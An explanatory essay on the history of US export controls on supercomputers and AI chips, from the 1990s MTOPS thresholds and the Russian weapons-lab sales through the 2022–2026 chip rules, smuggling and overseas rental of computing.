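The United States relaxed its export controls on fast computers while its own weapons laboratories were coming to depend more on such machines. CoCom, through which Western governments had jointly limited sales to communist countries, closed in March 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gave members no veto over each other's exports. The US government therefore had to set largely by itself the speed above which exporting a computer required a licence, and it changed that threshold repeatedly.

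In 1991 the agreement with Japan set the threshold for a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS. By August 2000 the licensing threshold for a group of countries that included China and Russia was 28,000 MTOPS, about 144 times higher, which amounts to a doubling roughly every 15 months. Those two figures come from different rules, but the pace was much the same within a single rule. The limit for civilian buyers in that group rose from 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996 to 190,000 in January 2002.

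### The four tiers

The Clinton administration announced in September 1993 that it would redefine a supercomputer as a machine of 2,000 MTOPS or more. Johnston reports that computer companies had lobbied for the change during and after the 1992 election campaign, partly because the old threshold had begun to cover office workstations. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete, though it did not represent the views of the panel behind the report.

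Officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency opposed the new figure, and the threshold that took effect in February 1994 was 1,500. The higher figure they had opposed took effect in January 1996, when the administration sorted countries into four tiers. The table follows *Export Controls* (1998), an audit of the 1996 decision by the General Accounting Office (GAO).

| Tier | Countries | When a seller needed a licence in 1996 |
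|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Never |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea, Poland and South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and those linked to weapons of mass destruction; above 7,000 for everyone else |
| 4 | Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan and Syria | Almost always, and the government would normally refuse |

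Most of the later problems concerned Tier 3, where the seller had to judge whether a buyer was civilian. Some industry and government officials told GAO that companies lacked the information to do this, particularly in China. Licensing officials also reviewed far fewer sales. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for fast computers in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997, while recorded exports rose about elevenfold.

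### The argument for letting slower machines go

The administration relied heavily on the 1995 study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Stanford University. In it, Goodman and colleagues applied the three conditions they had used to judge the Cold War controls: an important military need for fast computers, a target country able to use them, and a practical way to withhold them.

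Under these conditions, a sensible threshold lies between the speed of machines that anyone can get and the speed that important military work requires. A lower threshold burdens sellers without stopping buyers, and a higher one lets through the machines needed for that work. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues judged that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS could already no longer be controlled, and that the figure would reach 7,000 by 1997. Many American national security programmes used machines of about 7,000 MTOPS, or of 10,000 and above. On those figures, a threshold between 7,000 and 10,000 could still have done some good in 1997, but that range would disappear if ordinary computers improved faster than military needs grew.

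By 1998 it had nearly disappeared. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), concluded that controls on hardware were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found many military uses for fast computers, but had trouble finding an extremely important one that a country of concern would probably pursue effectively and that would be severely set back without machines that export controls could restrict. The Commerce Department presented the study as part of the periodic reviews that President Clinton had decided on in 1993, and it supplied much of the basis for further relaxation of the controls in 1999.

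### Whether "uncontrollable" had any evidence behind it

GAO thought the administration had acted on weak evidence. Its auditors found no data or analysis in the 1995 study to support the claim that machines of these speeds were uncontrollable. Goodman and colleagues named six factors that affect control, including a computer's size, its price, how easily it can be upgraded and how many have been sold, but gave only vague cut-off points. They argued that control fails about two years after a model goes on sale, because owners begin replacing their machines and the manufacturer loses track of the old ones. They also thought stopping the leakage would cost too much, but did not estimate the cost.

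The commissioning departments had also asked for an assessment of what countries of concern could do with fast computers, but the study covered only American uses. Its lead author told GAO that the government had not systematically collected the necessary data. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had information on how such countries could use the machines in nuclear weapons work, but the Commerce Department had not obtained it before the decision. Officials also could not explain why they had set the Tier 3 threshold for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, when the study had concluded that computers up to at least 4,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. One possible justification is that the lower figure kept American companies from openly supplying and servicing a weapons laboratory, even if the laboratory could find a computer elsewhere.

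GAO's second *Export Controls* report (1998), published on the same day, examined foreign availability, meaning whether a controlled buyer can get a comparable product from an unrestricted source abroad. GAO concluded that Tier 3 countries could not get machines above 2,000 MTOPS this way. American companies dominated the market, and their only global competitors were three Japanese companies. Two of the three reported no sales to Tier 3 countries, and Japan had its own export controls. No American company could name a Tier 3 sale it had lost to a foreign competitor. China, India and Russia had built some fast computers, but in small numbers and of lower quality. American officials could not confirm China's claim to have built a 13,000 MTOPS machine.

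William Reinsch, who was in charge of export controls at the Commerce Department, told a Senate hearing that GAO had probably given "the right answer to the wrong question" (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999). He largely accepted that no foreign industry could match the American one. But he said that China could meet many of its weapons needs with perhaps four to ten computers, and that a country could obtain ten without a competitive industry. He brought a new IBM chip, smaller than his fingernail, that would exceed 2,000 MTOPS by itself when it went on sale in a year or so. Reinsch wanted the debate to be about chips, which factories in many countries were making by the million, and he cited the 1998 market as proof that the study's predictions had come true.

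Reinsch's sales figures support his argument much better for slow machines than for fast ones. Manufacturers had sold millions of computers of up to 400 MTOPS, but only a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000 MTOPS and hundreds above that. They expected to lose track of a product at around a few thousand units, so control at 7,000 MTOPS was difficult in 1998 but not obviously hopeless. Reinsch himself said control could still work for the fastest machines.

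Reinsch and GAO also disagreed about which question to answer first. GAO wanted to establish how a country might use fast computers against American interests before asking what the government could control. Reinsch acknowledged that the administration had done the reverse. He said that people could do nuclear weapons design on an office computer, so selling office computers had some effect on national security, but that the government could do little about it.

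That argument for not studying the dangers is good for personal computers but weak for machines that had sold only in the hundreds. The government could still refuse to license those machines, and it needed to know which buyers to refuse. The Defense Department insisted that it had taken the risks into account in 1995, but it did not provide an analysis when GAO asked for one.

The Defense Department, which according to Reinsch had proposed the 1995 relaxation, had its own reason to favour exports. Military orders brought in less than 10 per cent of the computer companies' business, so the Pentagon depended on their foreign sales to pay for the research behind its next machines. Critics pointed out that the same department listed high-performance computing as an "enabling technology" for modern warfare and weapons of mass destruction. Reinsch answered that a technology can be useful for making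 weapons without being a "choke point", whose absence would stop production. As evidence, he cited the modest computers used to develop the existing American arsenal.

### American computers in Russian weapons laboratories

By then, relying on sellers' judgement had failed in Russia. In 1996 Hewlett-Packard and IBM applied to sell supercomputers to the Russian Ministry of Atomic Energy, and the administration refused both applications. Early in 1997 the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, revealed that he had obtained American supercomputers anyway.

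Silicon Graphics, a Californian company that had recently bought Cray Research, had sold the computers without a licence. They went to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two nuclear weapons design laboratories. Johnston cites press reports that rated them at about 4,500 MTOPS, a speed that was legal for a civilian buyer in Russia but more than twice the limit for a military one. Mikhailov boasted that they were ten times faster than any Russia had had before.

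The head of Silicon Graphics, Edward McCracken, said the Russians had described the intended work as environmental science and that his company had been naive. The laboratory's formal name, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, does not mention weapons, but the laboratory said on its website that it designed nuclear explosives, and the Commerce Department listed it as a weapons facility in a handbook for exporters. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in 2003 and paid a criminal fine of $1 million.

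IBM's case came to court sooner. The company had illegally sent 17 computers to Arzamas-16, Russia's other design laboratory. In July 1998 its subsidiary IBM East Europe/Asia pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and paid $8.5 million, the largest fine the law allowed.

Both companies broke existing rules, so a stricter threshold would not have prevented these sales. But the sales are evidence against a system in which the seller decided whether it needed permission. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project, who had defended the refusal to sell India a Cray, called it a "dishonor system" that rewarded exporters for not looking closely. He also told Congress that the US government would probably not have known about the Chelyabinsk sale if Mikhailov had kept quiet.

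### The 1998 defence act

Congress put new limits on computer sales into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, which Clinton signed in November 1997 over his officials' objections. A company that planned to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country had to notify the Commerce Department. Five agencies had ten days to consider each sale, and if any objected, the company had to apply for a licence. They objected to about 15 or 16 per cent of the notices.

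The act also required the president to give Congress 180 days' notice before raising the 2,000 MTOPS level. If computer speed doubles every 15 months, it rises by about a third in 180 days, so a level that was right when announced would be well out of date when it took effect. In 1999 Apple mocked the rule with an advertisement that showed tanks surrounding its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, which was fast enough to come under the controls. Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days in 2000.

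### Sales to China and the limits of site visits

Much of the concern behind the act was about China. GAO counted 77 American high-performance computers that went there between January 1996 and September 1997, more than went to any other Tier 3 country. Israel received 48, Russia 28 and India 19. The Chinese buyers were supposedly all civilian and no machine exceeded 7,000 MTOPS, so none of the 77 needed an individual licence.

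Sales then grew quickly. The Cox committee, a House select committee that investigated transfers of American technology to China, estimated that China might have received as many as 603 machines since 1996. However, 434 of those were planned sales that companies gave notice of in the first nine months of 1998, and Reinsch told the Senate that such sales often fell through.

The trade was smaller than the number of machines suggests. By GAO's figures, the first 77 had a combined rating of about 239,000 MTOPS. A good desktop computer in 1998 was rated at about 408 MTOPS, so the 77 machines matched the combined rating of roughly 585 desktops, and the country was buying millions of personal computers a year. But 585 separate desktops could not have done the same work, because a large simulation needs processors that can exchange data quickly.

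The 1998 act required the Commerce Department to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after delivery to a Tier 3 country. Visitors could confirm that the machine was where the buyer had promised to keep it, but not normally what it was doing, because a general-purpose computer looks the same whether it is forecasting the weather or simulating a warhead. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that an owner could easily conceal how a computer was being used. The visitors were mostly embassy staff without training in computers. An expert could learn more by examining the machine's internal records, but that would be expensive and intrusive.

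During the Cold War, the United States required guards and daily log inspections at some sites. By 1998, Commerce officials no longer reviewed logs, made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They told GAO that the exporter was responsible for safeguards.

Networks also made a computer's location less informative. Johnston describes a Silicon Graphics machine at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that was part of a larger network behind firewalls. An inspector who visited the machine might not have known who was using it from another building.

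Reinsch defended the visits as useful. He said that training had begun and that his staff learned more from the visits than whether the computer was there. But he objected to having to visit every machine and would have preferred to concentrate on suspicious buyers. A six-week trip to check 20 machines cost $30,000 to $40,000. That is at most $2,000 a visit, though, and the computers that companies planned to sell to China in 1998 averaged about $220,000 each. The shortage of trained people and the need for foreign governments' permission were probably more serious obstacles than the expense.

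Permission was hardest to get in China, which refused all such visits until June 1998, when it agreed with the United States to allow them only with its government's consent. By November, American officials had completed one check of a computer. Britain, France and Germany also refused foreign inspectors, so refusal alone was not a sign of guilt, but those governments made the checks themselves and sent Washington the results.

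### Which weapons programmes stood to gain

Most of this argument took place without an official account of what the computers could do for a foreign weapons programme. In December 1997 a House committee told the Energy and Defense Departments to provide one for machines between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. The Energy Department finished its study of nuclear weapons in June 1998. Both GAO reports summarise the study, which is the best official evidence from the period.

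The Energy Department found that the benefit of a faster computer depended on how complex the weapon was and, "even more importantly", on whether the programme had good, relevant test data. Without such data, a programme cannot validate its weapons codes, however fast they run. A programme with a very large archive of tests has already learned from them much of what it could learn from simulation. A programme somewhere in between should therefore benefit most.

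China had conducted 45 nuclear tests, the last in July 1996, and then signed the test ban while it was still developing new weapons. The Energy Department concluded that fast computers would have their "greatest potential impact" on the Chinese programme, particularly under a ban on testing. Russia would gain less because it had tested so much, although the computers could increase its confidence in its existing stockpile. So the sales to Russian laboratories, though the most flagrant breaches of the rules, were probably not the ones that could have helped a weapons programme most.

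India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, while the study was under way. The Energy Department judged that the test data might let them make better use of computers between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. The same machines had become more useful because the two countries could now check computed results against real tests. Computers in the lower part of that range fell below the threshold at which any licence or notice was required.

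For a newcomer the finding was different again. A country making its first weapons would probably manage only rudimentary ones, and personal computers were adequate for such simple designs. The Office of Technology Assessment had reached a similar conclusion in 1993. A threshold high enough to leave personal computers alone therefore could not keep a newcomer from the computing it needed for a first design. The United States applied its strictest rules to Tier 4, which included Iraq, Iran and North Korea, although for their nuclear programmes fast computers would have mattered least. (It had other reasons to restrict trade with those countries, including terrorism.)

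The study assessed potential rather than actual use, and it must have drawn heavily on American experience, though other countries need not have followed the same path. The Energy Department was also spending heavily on supercomputers for its own laboratories, so it had an interest in showing that they mattered. But the study's emphasis on test data and its finding about personal computers are more credible because both made fast machines seem less important. The Commerce Department said that specialists inside the Energy Department disagreed about how much the computers contributed, but GAO found no dissent recorded in the study.

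The Cox committee went further in its May 1999 report, judging that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work and was almost certain to use American ones for it. It also accepted that a country could design nuclear warheads without such machines, and that there was little information on how China was using them.

The report's judgement about the American machines was therefore mainly an inference. China had a weapons programme that could use the computers, had agreed to stop testing and had not allowed anyone to check how it used them. The inference is reasonable, because weapons designers everywhere else had used the best computers they could get, but it does not show that China used a particular American machine for weapons work or that doing so improved any warhead. Several American scholars, including the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, later criticised the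 report as a whole for drawing conclusions that its evidence did not support.

### Clusters and the end of MTOPS

Meanwhile, it was becoming easier to build a fast computer from a cluster of ordinary ones, connected by a network and running software that lets them share a single task. In April 1998, scientists at Los Alamos spent four days and about $150,000 connecting 70 commercially available processors into a cluster called Avalon. It was rated at nearly 38,000 MTOPS, more than five times the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3.

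Clusters performed worse than their ratings suggested. A program written for a Cray might run at 80 or 90 per cent of the machine's top speed, while programs on machines with many simple processors usually reached only 10 to 20 per cent, because the processors had to wait for data from each other. Problems that divided easily into separate parts lost little speed this way, but others needed new software that could take years to write. Denying China a Cray-type machine could therefore still cause delay and extra work, even if China could still get the same number of MTOPS.

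Manufacturers had also started selling computers that owners could speed up by adding processor boards, so a machine could leave the United States below the threshold and exceed it later. Johnston reports claims, made in June 1997, that China had obtained hundreds of computers above 2,000 MTOPS this way. When GAO asked government agencies about illegal upgrades in 1998, they provided no evidence of any, but officials could not inspect the machines and so were unlikely to have much evidence. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer suggested licensing each computer according to the highest speed it could reach, which would have dealt with added boards but not with clusters.

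The administration mostly responded by raising the thresholds. The table shows the changes for Tier 3, by date of announcement.

| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

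The August 2000 change also ended the separate treatment of military and civilian buyers below the threshold, a distinction sellers had found hard to apply. Sellers were still barred from supplying any computer they knew was for nuclear weapons work.

GAO had complained in 1998 that nobody had shown these computers to be uncontrollable, but in December 2000 it concluded that controlling them one machine at a time was ineffective because countries of concern could link ordinary computers together. It also concluded that MTOPS was an outdated measure. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* later defined "high performance computer" to include a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers. Exporters could not apply for a licence for such a cluster because it did not exist until the buyer assembled it.

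The United States stopped using MTOPS in April 2006, after the Wassenaar members had agreed on a replacement. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, the kind that most physical simulations use. It multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised type in Cray's classic machines, and by 0.3 for all others. The new threshold was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of weighted operations per second).

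A computer with vector processors that can perform one trillion such operations per second scores 0.9 and needs a licence, while an equally fast computer with ordinary processors scores 0.3 and does not. The weights differ because a vector machine usually gets closer to its top speed on a demanding simulation. A computer with ordinary processors could reach 2.5 trillion operations per second before it met the threshold, which was roughly 13 times the limit of 2002.

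The new measure did not count arithmetic on shorter numbers. That arithmetic later became the main work of AI chips, so the rules for those chips needed a different formula.

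## Export controls on AI chips, 2015 to 2026

By 2006 the United States had learned that a buyer could build a fast computer from parts that no export rule covered. It later restricted the parts, first denying them to particular Chinese laboratories and then limiting exports of the fastest chips to all of China.

The first important refusal of a chip export licence was over nuclear weapons. In 2013 China's Tianhe-2 became the world's fastest computer. China's National University of Defense Technology, part of the armed forces, had built it with Intel processors. According to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*, the machine was due to double in size in 2015 using more of the same processors, reaching a peak of 110 petaflops (110 thousand trillion operations per second). But in 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to keep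 supplying the machine, then rejected its application, according to eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers*.

In February 2015 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added China's National University of Defense Technology and three supercomputing centres to the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send listed organisations any goods covered by US export rules. The bureau wrote in *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) that the supercomputer Tianhe-2 and an older machine were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities", but it published no evidence for this.

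The refusal delayed the upgrade of Tianhe-2 by about three years, until its builders had Chinese chips to use. China got a faster supercomputer sooner than that. In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, which used processors designed in China, became the world's fastest at 93 petaflops, nearly three times the measured speed of Tianhe-2. A new processor takes years to design, so the refusal cannot have started the work on TaihuLight's processors, though it must have strengthened the argument for continuing to design chips in China.

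### The limits of a list

The Entity List depends on sellers knowing who their customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) that the defence university had kept buying after 2015 under another name and from four unlisted addresses. The bureau added the name and addresses to the list, along with Sugon, a supercomputer manufacturer that had publicly acknowledged military customers, and several other organisations. It added seven more supercomputing organisations in April 2021. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said then that supercomputing was vital for "many – perhaps almost all – modern weapons", including nuclear ones, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021).

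The most direct evidence that the controls have failed concerns the China Academy of Engineering Physics, China's main nuclear weapons institute, which has been on the US Entity List since 1997. In January 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that the academy had used resellers in China to obtain chips made by companies such as Intel and Nvidia at least a dozen times since 2020. The newspaper also found at least 34 of the academy's research papers from the previous decade that mentioned American chips. Nuclear experts judged that at least seven concerned maintaining the stockpile. Data Center Dynamics' *China's nuclear weapons lab has bought US chips for years despite bans* summarises the findings.

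*China shops around US bans to power its nuclear weapons research program* (The Register, 2023) points out that many of these products were on general sale in China. One was a graphics card for video games. The newspaper did not find that the academy had acquired the latest generation of chips, and a dozen purchases do not amount to a supercomputer. But the list had not kept American chips out of Chinese nuclear weapons research.

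Such small purchases have continued. In June 2026 a supercomputing centre in Jinan, listed in 2021, announced that it had bought Nvidia graphics cards and desktop AI computers for about $22,000, according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026). Anyone else in China could legally buy the desktop computers. A licensing office can do little about such a small purchase from a local shop.

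### The rule of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the fastest AI chips to everyone in China, instead of relying on lists of buyers. In late August it had already sent notices to the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD limiting some of their exports, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The new rule also covered parts for Chinese supercomputers, equipment for making advanced chips, and some products made abroad with American technology. Officials would deny most licence applications by default.

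In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls by saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to "improve calculations in weapons design and testing including for WMD", and named nuclear weapons as an example. It cited the listings of 2015, 2019 and 2021, and an intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. In explaining the limits on chipmaking, it mentioned the amount of computing needed "to model nuclear explosions".

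Most of the other reasons were unrelated to nuclear weapons. The bureau said China was using these systems to speed up military planning and decisions, run autonomous weapons, conduct electronic warfare and monitor its own citizens. Military AI has remained prominent in the public debate. In *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026), Gregory Allen, who helped develop AI weapons at the Pentagon, argued that American chips reaching China could threaten US military superiority.

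The rule's stated reasons did not include economic rivalry, but they were hard to separate from it. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Such a lead has commercial as well as military value, and the Chinese government has always described the controls as an attempt to hold back its economy.

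The nuclear reason for the rule was a real one. The US Energy Department had judged in 1998 that China's weapons programme stood to gain most from fast computers, and its reasons still applied. But it justifies only part of the rule. The supercomputer provisions apply to machines that can reach 100 petaflops on the 64-bit numbers that simulations use, slightly less than Intel's customers had planned for Tianhe-2. The limits on individual chips, which had by far the larger commercial effect, are based on the chips' speed at AI.

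### What the rules measure

The 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that met both of two tests. The first was a score calculated like the total processing performance in the 2026 rule, by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI models, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992, above the limit of 4,800. The second test was how fast the chip can exchange data with other chips, with a limit of 600 gigabytes per second. This speed mattered because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must constantly share their results.

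Because the rules restricted only chips that exceeded both limits, manufacturers could easily comply by lowering one figure. Nvidia slowed the A100's links from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, left its arithmetic speed unchanged, and sold it in China as the A800. The Register reports that the Chinese designer Biren, which relied on a Taiwanese factory that had to follow the American rules, cut its chip's transfer rate from 640 to 576 gigabytes per second. Neither change broke the rules, and manufacturers with a large Chinese market could in effect treat the limit as a design specification.

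A year later the bureau dropped the second test, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself. It also began to control some lower-scoring chips that packed a lot of computing into a small area, because buyers could otherwise have combined several small chips to do the work of a large one. The table shows how this affected Nvidia's main products, with scores calculated from the company's published speeds.

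| Chip | Score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Sale to China under the 2022 limits | Sale to China under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free | Licence needed |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Free | Licence needed |
| H20 | About 2,400 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Free until April 2025 |
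| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Licence needed |

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the new limits. Its arithmetic was slow enough to fall below them, but it had fast memory, which the score did not include and which matters a great deal for running a trained model. The old MTOPS thresholds had the same weakness, because any formula omits some aspects of performance that engineers soon learn to exploit.

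The score is also a poor measure of a chip's usefulness for weapons simulation, because chips get high scores for speed on numbers with few bits. Some newer AI chips are slower on 64-bit numbers than the ones they replaced.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), also extended the chip controls to dozens of other countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. The bureau repeated the warning about weapons of mass destruction and added that AI models trained on such chips could improve the design of these weapons. This claim differed from the one about Tianhe-2 because Chinese weapons designers were known to use simulation, while the bureau gave no example of an AI model improving a weapon.

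### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a worldwide rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, countries under US arms embargoes could buy practically none, and most others faced national quotas, typically equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s over three years. The scheme resembled the four tiers of 1996, except that its limits were based on total computing power as well as the speed of each product. It would also have required licences to export the parameters of the most powerful AI models, except open-weight ones.

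Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration, facing protests from chip companies and allied governments, announced that it would not enforce the rule.

US policy on chip sales to China changed several times in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has a performance score more than six times that of the H20.

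A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the property that had made the H20 attractive. A product's sales to China may not exceed half its sales in the United States, an American laboratory must test each shipment, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Several of the rule's conditions protect American customers from shortages. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security attributed the change to the need for American technological superiority and leadership in AI.

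Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the bureau, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The aim is to keep Chinese developers dependent on American products. Allowing the sales is hard to reconcile with the reasoning of 2022. If chips with a score of 5,000 were dangerous enough to withhold because of nuclear weapons, chips with a score of 15,800 should have been more so, unless the government had come to think that the nuclear danger was small or that the screening would take care of it. A Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had still sold no H200s to China by 24 February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

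The decision to ignore the quota rule had caused confusion about older rules. Some Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia apparently bought advanced chips without the licence required by the 2023 revision. One person in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had been sold this way in about a year, according to *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026). On 31 May 2026, the bureau published guidance that confirmed the requirement still applied but allowed data centres to keep using the chips they already had.

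### The rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 mainly covers chips that Chinese AI companies rent in other countries. Anyone who knowingly supplies a data centre that gives such companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance needs a licence. About 760 H200 chips reach that total, which is small by the standards of companies that train leading models.

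The bureau anticipated some obvious evasions. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, and the rule also covers a centre that starts serving Chinese customers after buying its chips, as Morrison Foerster explains. Centres that already provide this much computing to such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The new licence requirement for Brazil and four South-East Asian countries has an exception for many American-owned buyers. The rule also formally repeals most of the quota rule of January 2025.

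The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule curbing China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations said he had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The Treasury Secretary had just accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and is under criminal investigation in the United States. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have held back to avoid upsetting relations with China (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*).

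The rule puts much of the burden on sellers, who must investigate who owns and controls their customers. That approach failed in the 1990s, when Silicon Graphics sold computers to a Russian weapons laboratory. But a large data centre is harder to overlook than a few computers, and its customers pay monthly bills, so officials should at least have more records to examine.

### How many chips China has

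China has much less AI computing than the United States, partly because of the controls and partly because American companies had more money to spend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's known AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. The estimate covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of all such computing, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose their machines, so the true gap may be smaller.

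Chinese factories could not quickly make up the difference. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. A month earlier, the United States had reached an agreement that would let the United Arab Emirates alone import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Some private analysts' estimates of Huawei's output were several times higher than Kessler's. Part of the disagreement was about how to count chips whose main components came from Taiwan. Gregory Allen reported in 2025, citing government officials, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million of these components before discovering that they were for Huawei. Huawei's best chip uses two,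 so this was enough for about a million chips, five times Kessler's maximum for domestic production in 2025.

Smuggling has added to China's supply of AI chips, but nobody knows by how much. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Proven cases involve far fewer chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, about 5,000 chips at typical prices. The analysis group C4ADS helped the New York Times identify 12 organisations linked to the Chinese state that had bought restricted Nvidia chips after the 2022 rule.

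The size of AI systems has not been much protection against smuggling. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, once claimed that the company's latest systems were too big to smuggle, because a rack of 72 chips can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. In November 2026 Bloomberg found such a rack, identified by serial number, among the collateral for a loan to a company using a data centre in Shanghai, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The United States has always required a licence to ship chips of that generation to China. AI servers are also easier to maintain than Cray supercomputers were, because their owners can find engineers to keep them running almost anywhere.

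Renting chips abroad was probably at least as important as smuggling. Megaspeed alone reportedly made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Investigators are trying to establish whether some of the chips went to China, but they could serve Chinese customers without leaving Malaysia. If the figure Reuters heard for chips bought by overseas subsidiaries is right, Chinese companies got at least as many chips in a year through confusion about the rules as they did from smugglers.

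### Do the controls work?

Egan makes a good case that export controls work, at least for AI. Ideas and software spread easily, but chips are physical objects, and only a few companies in the world can make the best ones or the machines that produce them. The most persuasive evidence comes from Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the AI developer DeepSeek, said that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". More recently, The Business Times reported that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Both companies would like the controls to disappear and might exaggerate the harm, but a company competing for customers and investors gains little by advertising that it is short of computing.

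DeepSeek also showed how short the delay can be when it released its R1 model little more than four months after OpenAI's comparable o1. Egan replies that following takes less computing than leading, since the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a country with a fifth as much computing as its rival would need about a year and a half to match any given model. DeepSeek took less time, perhaps because it had learned from OpenAI's outputs and because one company can concentrate its chips on one project, whatever the national total.

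James Lewis argues in *H200* that the United States is repeating the mistakes of the 1990s. Lewis, a former official at the State and Commerce Departments, recalls that the MTOPS thresholds failed because slower chips could be combined and faster products kept appearing. He says the controls also encouraged China to build its own chip industry, which he ranks third in the world, and that American restrictions created foreign competitors in satellites, encryption and drones. He concedes that controls can make an opponent's programmes more expensive and its products worse, but he thinks these effects are too small to justify the damage to American industry, and he would rather the United States captured the market.

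Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit the US export limits, and the government has revised those limits repeatedly. Huawei has shown that linking many slower chips can still produce a powerful system. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that a Huawei system of 384 chips could do about 1.7 times as much AI arithmetic as Nvidia's best rack, which had 72 chips, though the Huawei system used nearly four times as much electricity.

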